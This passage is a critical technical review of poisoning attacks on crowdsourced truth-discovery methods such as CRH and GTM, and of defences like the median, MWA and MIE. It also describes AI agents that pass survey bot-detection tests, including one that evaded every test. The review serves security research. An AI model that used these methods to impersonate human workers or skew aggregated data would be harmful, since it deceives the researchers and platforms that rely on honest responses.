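Even a malicious worker with a high weight does little damage to an item if the honest answers lie close together, because the allowed range is narrow. Fang and colleagues measured how far their attack moved the estimates in three datasets when the attacker had full knowledge.

### The three datasets

| | Synthetic | Emotion | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
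| Workers | 500 | 38 | 152 |
| Items | 4,000 | 700 | 7,568 |
| Honest answers | 50,000 | 7,000 | 936,989 |
| Average answers per item | 12.5 | 10 | 123.8 |
| Targeted items | 400 | 60 | 100 |

The Emotion data are the headline ratings that Snow and colleagues collected. Fang and colleagues describe them as scores from −100 to 100, but raters used that scale only for valence, which is how positive or negative a headline is. The raters scored the six emotions from 0 to 100, so the scale for six sevenths of the items is half as wide as Fang and colleagues describe.

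The temperature forecasts in the Weather data come from only three providers (HAM weather, Weather Underground and World Weather Online), so the 152 workers are unlikely to be independent. Fang and colleagues don't explain how they got 152 workers from three providers.

The true values in the Synthetic data are drawn from between 20 and 30, and each worker has a standard deviation between 0 and 30, so the answers are very noisy. Calculated from these settings, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 4.9 for a plain average of 12.5 answers and about 4.0 for CRH. A server that ignored the workers and reported 25 for every item would have an error of only 2.9.

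Fang and colleagues chose the targeted items at random from those with at least ten answers. They ran each experiment 50 times and averaged the results, which varied very little between trials. With 10 percent malicious workers, the Emotion attack adds 60 false answers to 7,000 honest ones, so less than 1 percent of all answers are false.

They compared their attack with two simpler ones. In the maximum attack, malicious workers always report the upper end of the allowed range. In the random attack, each malicious worker reports a random value from that range.

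### Results for CRH and GTM

The optimised attack did more damage than both simpler attacks, and its damage grew considerably as more malicious workers joined. The random attack increased the error only slightly.

Random values are a weak attack on a plain average. If the honest mean is in the middle of an allowed range of width R, a malicious answer at either end has a squared distance of R²/4 from it. A random answer has an average squared distance of R²/12, so it causes a third as much squared error. Several random answers also partly cancel each other, so four of them cause only a twelfth as much squared error as four answers at the same end.

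The maximum attack is a stronger comparison, but it causes less error than it could on items where the lowest honest answer is farther from the honest mean than the highest. For ten normally distributed honest answers, always choosing the farther of the two increases the average squared distance from the mean by 40 percent, from about 2.7 to about 3.8 times the variance. An attacker could therefore beat the maximum attack on such data without any optimisation.

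For CRH and GTM without added defences, Fang and colleagues state only one error as a number, the 93.69 for Emotion under CRH with 10 percent malicious workers. They present the other results in graphs, where the top of the vertical axis gives an upper limit for the mean squared shift. In the table, the number in brackets is the square root of that limit, which is in the same units as the answers.

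| Data | CRH, 5–30% malicious | GTM, 5–30% malicious | CRH, 20% malicious | GTM, 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 160 (12.6) | 160 (12.6) | 60 (7.7) | 60 (7.7) |
| Emotion | 375 (19.4) | 300 (17.3) | 150 (12.2) | 100 (10.0) |
| Weather | 60 (7.7) | 50 (7.1) | 30 (5.5) | 15 (3.9) |

The 20 percent limits come from tests in which the attacker saw 30 to 100 percent of the honest answers on the targeted items, so an attacker with full knowledge might exceed them.

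The axis limits for GTM are equal to or lower than those for CRH. This is weak evidence that GTM resists the attack somewhat better, because an axis can extend well above the highest result. GTM computes its estimates from z-scores, so limits this large make sense only if the researchers converted the results back to the original scale.

### What an error of 93.69 means

Fang and colleagues report in the introduction to the attack paper that the attack can increase the average estimation error of the sentiment values, which range from −100 to 100, to 93.69. They state that all distances in their experiments are squared. The square root of 93.69 is 9.7, so the attack moved the targeted estimates by about 9.7 points, rather than 94, in root mean square.

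A root mean square shift of 9.7 points is about 5 percent of the full valence scale and 10 percent of each emotion scale. The typical shift may be smaller, because squaring gives large shifts extra influence. For example, if the attack moved valence scores twice as far as emotion scores, a root mean square of 9.7 would mean shifts of 8.1 points on the emotions and 16.2 on valence.

The number also doesn't measure how much accuracy the server lost, because the baseline is the pre-attack estimate and not the truth. Suppose the pre-attack estimates already had a root-mean-square error of 18 points against experts' scores, and the attack pushed them in directions unrelated to those errors. The mean squared error would rise from 324 to about 418, and the root-mean-square error from 18 to only 20.4.

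A shift of 9.7 points is much smaller than one of 94, but it can still matter, for instance if a company acts whenever a score passes a threshold.

### Whether the weights can explain it

If the honest workers' relative weights don't change, the shift on an item equals the malicious workers' share of the total weight multiplied by the gap between their answer and the pre-attack estimate. With 10 percent malicious workers, each targeted Emotion item has ten honest answers and one malicious one. If all eleven are weighted equally, the malicious share is 1/11, so a shift of 9.7 points requires a gap of about 106 points.

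No emotion score can have such a gap, because its scale is only 100 points wide. Valence scores can have a wider gap, but they make up only a seventh of the items.

Under equal weights, the largest possible average squared shift is 95.6 if a seventh of the targeted items are valence scores and the rest are emotion scores. On an emotion score, the worst case is nine honest raters answering 0 and one answering 100. Their mean is 10, so a malicious answer of 100 has a gap of 90 and moves the estimate by 8.2 points, for a squared shift of 66.9. The same split on the valence scale gives a gap of 180 and a squared shift of 267.8.

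Equal weights could therefore produce 93.69 only if the honest raters split nine to one between the two ends of the scale on almost every targeted item. Real headline ratings are very unlikely to split that way, so the malicious workers probably held more than an equal share of the weight. The next table gives the share they would need for smaller gaps, assuming the same gap on every item and equal weights for the ten honest workers.

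| Gap in points | Malicious share of the weight | Malicious weight relative to an honest worker's |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12% | 1.4 times |
| 60 | 16% | 1.9 times |
| 50 | 19% | 2.4 times |
| 40 | 24% | 3.2 times |
| 30 | 32% | 4.8 times |

Under the printed CRH rule, a short answer record can give a malicious worker about 1.4 times the weight of an average honest one, as calculated earlier. Even then, the attack needs a gap of almost 80 points. The gap could be smaller if the honest workers on the targeted items had below-average weights, for instance from rating many headlines and so accumulating more distance. The attack can also shift weight between honest workers. This happened in the example with five workers and three temperatures, where a bad honest worker contributed to the shift.

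The limits from the graphs make 93.69 harder to explain. At a malicious fraction of 30 percent, each Emotion item has four malicious answers instead of one. With equal weights and unchanged gaps, the mean squared shift would be almost ten times 93.69, or about 925, but the graph's axis ends at 375. The smaller increase would be consistent with each malicious worker already having at least five times an honest worker's weight at 10 percent, because the malicious share of the total weight would already be large and could not increase as much.

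CRH could hardly give malicious workers that much weight. An average honest worker in the Emotion data has a weight of about 3.7, so a malicious worker would need about 18.5. Because CRH weights are logarithms, the malicious worker's total distance from the estimates would have to be about a hundred-millionth of the total for all workers. That is far too small for someone whose answers are dozens of points from the estimates.

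Fang and colleagues give the fraction as 10 percent both times they mention 93.69, but the numbers would fit together more easily if it were the result for 20 percent, where each item has two malicious answers. With equal weights, the gap would then be 58 points and the predicted error at 30 percent about 275, which is within the limit. The paper has no table of results that would settle the question, so anyone who wants to cite 93.69 as evidence of what 10 percent of workers can do should first reproduce it.

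### The 2019 test on weather websites

In a test with 30 cities, Huang and colleagues added one, two, three or four malicious sources to 16 weather websites, so that 5.9, 11.1, 15.8 or 20 percent of all sources were malicious.

The root-mean-square error against the true temperatures rose as malicious sources joined. The graph's error axis runs from 1 to 1.6, so four malicious sources added at most 0.6. The paper doesn't say whether the temperatures are in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It also doesn't include a random or maximum attack for comparison, so we can't tell from this test how much the optimisation contributed.

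The CRH formula predicts a small effect when malicious sources answer every item. Suppose the 16 honest sites were equally accurate, with independent and normally distributed errors, and the four malicious sources always reported the farther end of the range. By a rough calculation, the malicious sources would together hold about 14 percent of the weight instead of 20, because their large errors on all 30 cities would lower their weights. They would shift the estimates by about 0.3 standard deviations of the honest temperatures.

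The results of the two studies can't be put side by side, because the studies differ in both design and measurement.

| | Huang and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest workers | 16 | 38 to 500 |
| Items | 30 | 700 to 7,568 |
| Targeted items | all 30 | 60 to 400 |
| Highest malicious fraction | 20% | 30% |
| Distance measured from | true temperature | pre-attack estimate |
| Measure | root mean square | mean square |

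Taking square roots removes only one of these differences. If the error against the truth rises from 1.2 to 1.5 degrees, the attack could have moved the estimates by anything from 0.3 to 2.7 degrees in root mean square, depending on how the shifts combined with the existing errors. If the shifts and errors were unrelated, the estimates would have moved by 0.9 degrees.

Even the two weather datasets differ. Fang and colleagues cite the web page *Data Sets for Data Fusion Experiments* as their source. The weather collection on that page, contributed by Laure Berti-Equille and Luna Dong, covers 30 cities and 18 websites, with readings every 45 minutes on one day in March 2010, but the attack paper describes 88 cities and three forecast providers. Huang and colleagues cite a 2010 research paper that the web page lists as the detailed description of the same collection. Their data match the collection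 fairly well, apart from two missing websites.

### What determines the damage

The width of the allowed range caps the gap. This may be why the limits for Weather are lower than those for Emotion, although errors in different units aren't really comparable. For example, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies any mean squared shift by 3.24.

When all answers have equal weight, doubling the malicious share of the answers on an item doubles the shift and quadruples the squared shift. The malicious fraction of the whole crowd only approximates this share, because Fang and colleagues round down the number of malicious answers on each item. The table compares an item with ten honest answers, as in Emotion, with one that has 120, close to the average in Weather. The percentages are the malicious share of the answers on each item.

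| Malicious fraction | With 10 honest answers | With 120 honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 (0%) | 6 (4.8%) |
| 10% | 1 (9.1%) | 13 (9.8%) |
| 15% | 1 (9.1%) | 21 (14.9%) |
| 20% | 2 (16.7%) | 30 (20.0%) |
| 25% | 3 (23.1%) | 40 (25.0%) |
| 30% | 4 (28.6%) | 51 (29.8%) |

Each targeted Emotion item gets one false answer whether 10 or 15 percent of workers are malicious. The number of malicious workers rises from four to six, so each gives about 10 answers instead of 15. Any difference in damage between the two fractions would therefore have to come from each malicious worker giving fewer answers, or from which workers share an item's false answers.

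Collecting more honest answers per item helps the server if the number of malicious workers stays the same. With equal weights and the same spread of honest answers, the mean squared shift caused by one malicious answer is less than a fiftieth as large among 120 honest answers as among ten.

However, if the attacker can keep the same malicious fraction, extra answers can make the attack worse. More honest answers usually include more extreme ones, which widen the allowed range. For normally distributed answers, the farther end of the range is about 1.9 standard deviations from the mean with ten answers and about 2.8 with 120. With equal weights and a malicious fraction of 10 percent, this makes the possible mean squared shift about two and a half times as large, but the attacker needs 13 false answers per item instead of one.

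### Tests that are missing

Neither study compares its attack with the simple rule of always reporting the end of the range farther from the pre-attack estimate. That comparison would show whether the gradient method achieves more than this rule. Neither study tests the full gradient, which includes the effect of false values on the weights, or compares its attack with the best possible one on a small problem.

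Such a comparison would take little compute. In the earlier example with one malicious worker and three temperatures, trying every combination of values in steps of a tenth of a degree takes 158,661 runs of CRH. With 20 targeted items and one malicious answer on each, checking every combination of range ends takes about a million runs. This second check could miss better values inside the ranges, but it would show whether the gradient method often settles on a poor combination of range ends.

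The studies also don't test the attack on a server that uses a plain average, so they don't show whether CRH's weights reduce or increase the damage. If malicious workers get higher weights than honest ones, the plain average might be safer. Repeating the Emotion attack with each worker's distances averaged instead of summed would show how much of the damage depends on short records.

Snow and colleagues compared their crowd's ratings with experts' scores for the same headlines, so researchers could also measure how much less accurate the attack makes the Emotion estimates. Tahmasebian and colleagues' comparative study tests only yes-or-no questions, so it isn't an independent check on any of these results.

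## What the attacker must know and control

An attacker rarely sees every honest answer, so Fang and colleagues also tested one who knows the server's method but sees only some of the honest answers on the targeted items. They suggest that such an attacker might get these answers by bribing workers, breaking into their computers or stealing their passwords. Someone with a worker's password could presumably also change that worker's answers, but the attacker in this test only reads them.

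### Guessing the pre-attack estimates

With part of the data missing, the attacker can't compute the pre-attack estimates and has to guess them. Fang and colleagues use bootstrapping, a standard statistical technique that draws many new samples from a sample one already has. For each targeted item, the attacker does the following:

1. Start with equal weights for all the honest workers whose answers are visible.
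2. Draw workers at random from this group, with replacement, until the draw is as large as the group. Some workers will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the weighted average of the drawn answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 500 averages, and take their mean as the guess.
5. When every targeted item has a guess, recompute the weights from the workers' distances and go back to step 2, until the numbers settle.

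The attacker then runs the usual gradient loop on the visible and false answers, with the guesses as the baseline.

Suppose the attacker sees five of the ten made-up headline ratings: 20, 30, 40, 45 and 60. Their mean is 39, and the mean of all ten is 40. One bootstrap draw might be 20, 30, 30, 45 and 60, with a mean of 37. Another might be 20, 40, 45, 60 and 60, with a mean of 45. With equal weights, the mean over all possible draws is exactly 39, so the bootstrap gives the attacker the mean they already had, plus random noise of about 0.3 points.

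Unequal weights make a small difference. If the worker who answered 60 counts twice as much as the others, the weighted average of the five ratings is 42.5, but the mean over all possible draws is 41.6. About a third of the draws leave this worker out, and those average 33.75. In this example, the bootstrap partly undoes the weighting, which wouldn't generally bring the guess closer to the server's estimate.

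Fang and colleagues compared the attack with and without the bootstrap when 20 percent of workers were malicious and the attacker saw between 30 and 100 percent of the honest answers on each targeted item. The damage grew as the attacker saw more. The bootstrap version did better than the random and maximum attacks in most cases. It also did slightly more damage than the version without the bootstrap, which they attribute to more accurate guesses.

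The formulas give little reason to expect noise to make the guesses more accurate, but it might help by moving the baseline slightly away from the estimate CRH computes from the visible answers. A loop that starts its false values at the baseline would then no longer have a gradient of exactly zero.

Missing answers also narrow the range the attacker considers safe. The next table gives a calculation for an item with ten normally distributed honest answers and equal weights, where the attacker reports the highest answer they can see.

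| Visible answers | Mean squared shift compared with seeing all ten |
|---|---|
| 3 | 45% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 7 | 81% |
| 10 | 100% |

An attacker who sees three answers out of ten can do almost half as much damage as one who sees them all. In the Weather data, which has 124 answers per item, an attacker who sees 30 percent of them can do about 70 percent as much.

The attacker also estimates the workers' weights poorly. In the Emotion data, each honest worker gave about 16 answers on the 60 targeted items, and at 30 percent visibility the attacker sees about five of those. The server computes the same worker's weight from about 184 answers. CRH sums distances, so fewer answers give a smaller sum, and honest workers look much more reliable in the attacker's simulation than they will on the server. The malicious workers, with about 13 answers each, look less reliable by comparison, so the attacker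 will tend to underestimate their influence. This mostly slows the loop down, because the size of the weights doesn't affect the direction of a step.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Fang and colleagues support the bootstrap with a theorem about CRH. They define Q as the gap between the weighted average of the visible answers and the pre-attack estimate, divided by a measure of the gap's typical size. According to the theorem, the resampled version of Q has the same distribution as Q as the number of visible workers on the item tends to infinity.

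The theorem is about the spread of the errors, but the attacker uses only the mean of the draws. Fang and colleagues summarise it as convergence to the estimate computed from "all the observed values at once". Without the bootstrap, the attacker would use that same estimate, so the theorem is no reason to prefer the bootstrap.

The theorem assumes that each worker's answers follow a normal distribution centred on the pre-attack estimate. This rules out workers who consistently rate too high or too low, and it can't hold exactly on a scale bounded at 0 and 100. The theorem also treats the pre-attack estimate as a fixed number, although it is an average of the honest answers and changes with them. The proof checks conditions on the individual answers but leaves out the weights, which CRH computes from the same answers.

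The printed definition of Q also seems to contain a mistake. It divides the standard error of the weighted average by the square root of the number of workers, but the standard error already accounts for that number. With ten equally reliable workers, Q would have a standard deviation of about 3.2, whereas the proof uses an approximation in which it is 1.

At 30 percent visibility, the attacker sees only three answers on an Emotion item. Drawing three workers from these, with repeats allowed, gives only ten different combinations, so the 500 draws repeat them many times. One draw in nine consists of the same worker three times.

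### When the method is unknown

Chen, Yang and colleagues, in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, drop the assumption that the attacker knows the server's method. In their attack, SubPac (2023), the attacker picks a well-known method as a substitute, computes a strong attack against it and submits the resulting labels to the real server, hoping they work there too.

SubPac also chooses which items each malicious worker labels, within a fixed budget of labels. The choices of items and answers are both discrete, so Chen and colleagues replace each one with a probability between 0 and 1, which a gradient method can adjust, and then round the result. The objective rewards changes in the server's results and penalises malicious workers for disagreeing with the results from before the attack.

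The SubPac experiments used only categorical labels. Workers judged the order of events in a text, whether one sentence follows from another, the sentiment of company reviews and whether two descriptions refer to the same product. The first two sets come from Snow and colleagues, who also collected the emotion scores, which SubPac doesn't use. SubPac's general formula for aggregation picks the option with the largest total weight, so it would need changes to handle an average of numbers.

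The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of substitute. On the event-order data, an attack computed against majority voting overturned 38 percent of the correct results on a server that used majority voting, but none on a server that used the Dawid-Skene model. An attack computed against Dawid-Skene worked on all eight methods tested, with success rates between 22 and 75 percent.

These rates depend on malicious workers who label far more items than honest ones. On the product data, five malicious workers made up less than 3 percent of the crowd, and attacks computed against Dawid-Skene and a simpler related method overturned 55 percent of the correct results on average. The budget formula suggests that each of the five labelled half of the 8,315 items, or more than 4,000, while an average honest worker labelled 142. If so, the five supplied about 45 percent of all labels.

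SubPac did much worse when the attacker could see the honest labels on only 30 percent of the items and attacked only those. It then overturned between 0.16 and 1.84 percent of the correct results, while the attack from Miao and colleagues' *Attack under Disguise* overturned at most 0.31 percent. Limited knowledge may not be the only reason, because SubPac also overturned fewer than 6 percent in another test on the event-order data, where the attacker saw everything but each malicious worker labelled at most 40 percent of the items.

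For numeric labels, knowing the exact method may matter less. Since the direction of a fixed-weight step doesn't depend directly on the weights, attacks on CRH and GTM will often push a false value towards the same end of its range. Fang and colleagues ran false values computed for CRH against GTM, and vice versa, when testing defences. They graph the results but don't discuss how well the attacks carried over.

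Choosing which items to target could help an attacker considerably when labels are numeric. With equal weights and the same gap, the squared shift from one false answer is 3.4 times as large on an item with five honest answers as on an item with ten. Fang and colleagues choose the targeted items at random, so their attack does not use this advantage.

The malicious workers are free to answer only targeted items, an important advantage they would lose if the server assigned items at random. To reach 15 of the 60 targeted Emotion items, a malicious worker would then have to answer about 175 of the 700 items, almost as many as an average honest worker. Malicious workers would no longer have the short answer record that protects them under the printed CRH rule. They could agree with the consensus on the other 160 items, but an attacker with partial knowledge doesn't see the honest answers there.

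### Learning from published results

Many crowd systems constantly publish new estimates, and an attacker can learn from them. Suppose ten honest sensors keep averaging 40 and the server publishes the plain average of all sensors. A malicious sensor reports 85 in one round, and the server publishes 44.1. In the next round it reports 10, and the server publishes 37.3. The report fell by 75 and the result by 6.8, so the attacker can work out, without seeing any honest readings, that the malicious sensor has about one eleventh of the weight and that the honest average must be 40.

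Real temperatures and traffic speeds change between rounds, so an attacker would need many rounds to separate their own effect from these changes. But the effect measured on a CRH server would include how the weights respond, which the fixed-weight gradient leaves out. The attacker would still have to guess the allowed range, because published averages don't reveal the lowest and highest honest answers.

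The DeepPois attack automates this kind of learning. It uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually favours those that earned more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observable Data Poisoning Attack in Crowdsensing Systems* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) presents the attack, which was designed for systems that collect data from people's devices. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attacker sees only the data from their own devices and the results the server announces. The server runs TruthFinder, another truth discovery method.

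The attack's total reward rose with training and exceeded that of two simpler attacks. The reward doesn't measure error in degrees or points, so this result can't be compared with the shifts that Fang and colleagues measured. Zhang and Li (2022) also proposed a multi-round attack on truth discovery.

Zheng and colleagues assume an even better-informed attacker, who observes the server's defence and adapts to it.

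### Getting fake workers into the crowd

All these attacks require one person to control several workers. Recent evidence on how easily someone could do this comes mainly from online surveys, which recruit people on the same kinds of platforms as labelling tasks.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys. It keeps to an invented age, education and income, keeps track of its earlier answers, and can imitate human typing and mouse movements. Westwood gave it 20 standard attention-check questions, 300 times each, and it made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts. Completing a survey with the agent cost about 5 cents, while a typical survey might pay $1.50.

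To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without the part of the agent that types and moves the mouse. The 99.8 percent pass rate therefore measures how convincing the answers are, not how often such an agent could open and keep an account on a survey platform.

This is the main objection that Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) raise in *Reply to Westwood*. They distinguish a person who answers with AI help, an agent that completes a survey when given the link, and an agent that stays active on a platform for months without human help. They argue that Westwood demonstrated the second, but that his warnings depend on the third. Platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch check devices, keep long records of each participant and look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

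The last of these checks matters most for poisoning, because an attacker needs several accounts that push in the same direction. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, but he wrote in his October 2025 draft that he withheld only the scripts that submit answers to the survey website.

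Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) report the best measurements so far in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Their survey contained 12 hidden tests for AI, and they gave it to people they met in person, AI agents and participants from seven online platforms. Five of the tests worked well, including typing patterns, instructions in transparent text that only software would notice, and tasks that are easy for AI but too hard for most people.

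| Respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People met in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific participants and the people met in person could be due to chance. Failing a test doesn't prove that AI gave the answers, since people online may look things up or paste text. Still, Mechanical Turk stands out, and Snow and colleagues bought their emotion scores there in 2008.

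A preprint funded by Prolific found far fewer AI responses. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the researchers flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent of the 400 from Mechanical Turk. They recruited participants with high approval ratings and used Prolific's detection tool, which correctly classified 125 AI-completed surveys and 124 human ones. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't check the tool and that Prolific has a financial interest in the result.

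Andrew Gordon, the preprint's lead author, thinks the flagged responses on Mechanical Turk came from old-fashioned scripts, because their answers were poor and chatbots did much better on the same survey. The difference would matter for truth discovery, which should give less weight to a script that answers carelessly but would give more to an agent that usually agrees with the consensus.

Surveys that anyone can join through a public link are much more exposed. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that opened in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them.

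Honest workers also use AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though some may have done so for reasons other than using AI. Nobody was coordinating them, but if several workers asked the same chatbot for a rating, they would probably make similar mistakes, and CRH and GTM would treat their agreement as evidence of reliability.

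### What an undetected worker costs

Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could pass as human. The tests caught every agent whose designer knew nothing about the survey. One designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, and the tests never caught the final version of that designer's agent. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. So besides the honest answers and the aggregation method, an attacker may need to know how the platform detects AI.

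Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are unlikely to be common, because running them would lose money. That is a good argument about people who fake surveys for the pay, but it applies less to someone who wants to change the result. The Emotion attack with 10 percent malicious workers uses four of them, which at $6.23 each would cost about $25, not counting the work of building the agent.

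Numeric labels might also be easier to fake than survey answers. The most effective of the tests relied on typing, and a worker who only moves a slider types nothing. Zhang and colleagues also tested how respondents used a slider, but that test wasn't among the five that worked.

### From fake workers to an optimised attack

Westwood calculated how many fake respondents would have changed the apparent leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 real respondents, and between 10 and 52 fake ones would have been enough, depending on the poll. He didn't enter fake respondents into any of them. The leads were very small, so the result reflects the closeness of the race more than how far a few respondents can move a number.

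He also told the agent to favour one party, and its ratings of the parties on a scale from 0 to 100 changed dramatically. Fake respondents who answer 50 points above the real mean raise a plain average by one point if they make up 2 percent of the sample. In a survey of 1,500 people, that takes 31 fake respondents. Such an attack needs no optimisation, because polls don't usually give respondents more weight for agreeing with the others.

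There is therefore much stronger evidence that fake workers can join than that anyone has used them for an optimised attack on numeric truth discovery. Fang et al. and Huang et al. added false values to existing data, and neither study used traffic reports from a navigation service. Ramirez et al. describe PALDA, an optimised attack on aggregated location data, which its designers simulated on six sets of location records.

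None of these works documents an optimised numeric attack on a working service. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful attack would use values within the range that honest workers report, and the malicious workers could have high weights. If the server kept only its final estimates, investigators would have almost nothing to examine afterwards.

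## Defences and what they assume

A server often can't detect an attack, so a defence is most useful if it doesn't depend on detecting one. The simplest such defence replaces the average with the median, the middle answer in sorted order, or the mean of the middle two if the number of answers is even.

### The plain median

The ten made-up headline ratings from earlier are 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 60 and 85. Their median is 37.5, halfway between the fifth and the sixth. If a malicious worker adds an eleventh rating, the median becomes the sixth of the eleven, which is 40 if the new rating is high and 35 if it is low. The attacker can therefore move the estimate by at most 2.5 points, however extreme the rating.

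Suppose n honest and m malicious workers answer an item, and m is smaller than n. The median then lies between the honest answers with ranks (n − m + 1)/2 and (n + m + 1)/2. If these ranks aren't whole numbers, each limit is the mean of the two honest answers on either side. The median therefore stays within the range of the honest answers as long as most workers on the item are honest. If honest workers are a minority, the malicious workers can set the median to any value.

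With many answers, malicious workers can push the median no higher than the 1/(2(1 − α)) quantile of the honest answers. The next table gives the resulting shifts, calculated for normally distributed honest answers. For comparison, the last column shows a plain average of 120 honest answers when the malicious workers all report the farther end of the allowed range.

| Malicious fraction | Highest honest percentile | Shift of the median, in standard deviations | Shift of a plain average |
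|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56th | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 63rd | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 71st | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 83rd | 0.97 | 1.12 |

With only ten honest answers, the allowed range is narrower, and the median gives almost no more protection than the plain average against an attacker who stays inside it. One malicious answer within the range shifts the median by about 0.17 standard deviations (root mean square) and the average by about 0.18.

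The median can also do worse than the average when honest workers disagree sharply. If five answer 0 and five answer 100, the median is 50, and one malicious answer of 100 moves it to 100. The plain average would rise only from 50 to 54.5.

The median is also less accurate when nobody attacks. For ten normally distributed answers of equal quality, its mean squared error is 38 percent higher than that of the plain average, and the difference approaches 57 percent as the number of answers grows. The median also does not weight workers by reliability, which is the main advantage of truth discovery.

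If the server assumes a limit on the number of false ratings, it can calculate how much damage is possible without knowing who is malicious. If it has eleven ratings and at most one is false, the median of the ten honest ratings must lie between the mean of the fifth and sixth ratings and the mean of the sixth and seventh. For the headline with a malicious rating of 85, this range is 37.5 to 42.5.

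### Median-of-Weighted-Average

Fang and colleagues tried to combine the median's robustness with CRH's weights. Their first defence, Median-of-Weighted-Average (MWA), works as follows:

1. Give all workers equal weights.
2. For each item, sort the workers by their answers and divide them into L groups.
3. Compute the weighted average of each group, and take the median of the L averages as the estimate.
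4. Recompute the weights with the CRH formula and return to step 2, until the numbers settle.

If each group in step 3 is a consecutive block of the sorted list, the group averages are already in order. Their median is the middle group's average when L is odd and the mean of the middle two averages when L is even. The server does not use the answers in the other groups when it computes the estimate.

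MWA is therefore a form of weighted trimmed mean, an average that leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers. Fang and colleagues use five groups for the Synthetic and Weather data, which leaves out 40 percent at each end, and four groups for Emotion, which leaves out 25 percent at each end.

Suppose two malicious workers both rate the made-up headline 85, making twelve ratings in four groups of three. With equal weights, the middle two groups are (30, 35, 40) and (45, 50, 60), which average 35 and 51.7, so the estimate is 43.3. The ten honest ratings alone, in groups of two, three, three and two, would give 37.5. The attack therefore shifts MWA's estimate by 5.8 points, compared with 7.5 for a plain average and 5 for the median.

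Neither false rating is in the middle groups. They distort the result by pushing honest ratings down the order, so that higher honest ratings move into the middle. Fang and colleagues instead attribute the damage that remains at high malicious fractions to each group having more malicious workers on average, which makes its weighted average less robust. That would fit groups formed at random, but sorting collects extreme answers in the end groups. With four groups, answers at the end of the range enter the middle only when they exceed about a quarter of the total, as they do in the Emotion data at a malicious fraction of 30 percent.

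MWA reduced the error in the experiments but didn't eliminate it. On Weather, when 30 percent of workers were malicious and used false values computed for CRH, the mean squared shift was still 14.57, or about 3.8 degrees in root mean square. The graph for undefended CRH on the same data has an upper limit of 60, or 7.7 degrees. Fang and colleagues don't say whether they measured MWA's shift from its own pre-attack estimates or from those of CRH. If they used CRH's, part of the 14.57 is the difference between the two methods.

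They also didn't test the plain median, which might have done as well. For many normally distributed answers with equal weights, a malicious fraction of 30 percent can shift MWA with five groups by 0.58 standard deviations, almost exactly as far as it can shift the median. The weights can have little effect on this shift, because they only affect the average within the middle fifth, where the answers are close together. MWA's main advantage over the median is that it is more accurate without an attack. By the same kind of calculation, its mean squared error is 39 percent above that of the plain average with five groups and 20 percent above it with four.

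### Maximize Influence of Estimation

Fang and colleagues' second defence removes suspicious workers before running CRH. They call it Maximize Influence of Estimation (MIE), and it scores each worker by how much the estimates change when that worker leaves:

φ(u) = (1/n_u) Σ (x̂_i with everyone − x̂_i without u)²

The sum runs over all items, and n_u is the number of items that worker u answered. The server then looks greedily for the group of workers with the highest total score. It picks the highest scorer, then the next highest, and so on, until the group has as many workers as there are malicious workers.

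Fang and colleagues define a group's score as the sum of its members' individual scores. Replacing a top scorer with anyone else cannot raise that sum, so the server can find the best group by sorting the individual scores and taking the highest. They describe the search as NP-hard in general and prove that the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, of the highest possible total, but this guarantee adds nothing because sorting already finds the highest total.

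Measuring a group's combined effect would be harder but more relevant, because malicious workers can mask one another. Suppose three of them rate the headline 85, and the plain average of all thirteen ratings is 50.4. Removing one malicious worker changes the average by only 2.9, because the other two remain. Removing the honest worker who answered 10 changes it by 3.4, so that worker has the highest score. If the server removes three workers, it drops the honest 10 and two of the four workers who answered 85, and the estimate is still 47.5 instead of the honest workers' average of 40.

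The server would choose correctly here if it scored groups of ratings by their combined effect, because removing three of the 85s changes the average by 10.4, more than removing any other three ratings. However, it would have to compare many groups. At a malicious fraction of 10 percent, there are 111,930 ways to choose four workers from the 42 in the Emotion data, and at 30 percent there are about 21 trillion ways to choose sixteen from 54.

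With more items, an honest worker is less likely to be the outlier on all of them, which makes malicious workers easier to find, but masking still matters. The next table gives a calculation for Emotion-like data, assuming ten normally distributed honest answers per item, equal weights, and malicious workers who always report the highest honest answer.

| Malicious fraction | Malicious answers per targeted item | Malicious worker's score relative to an average honest worker's |
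|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2.0 times |
| 20% | 2 | 1.4 times |
| 25% | 3 | 1.0 times |
| 30% | 4 | 0.7 times |

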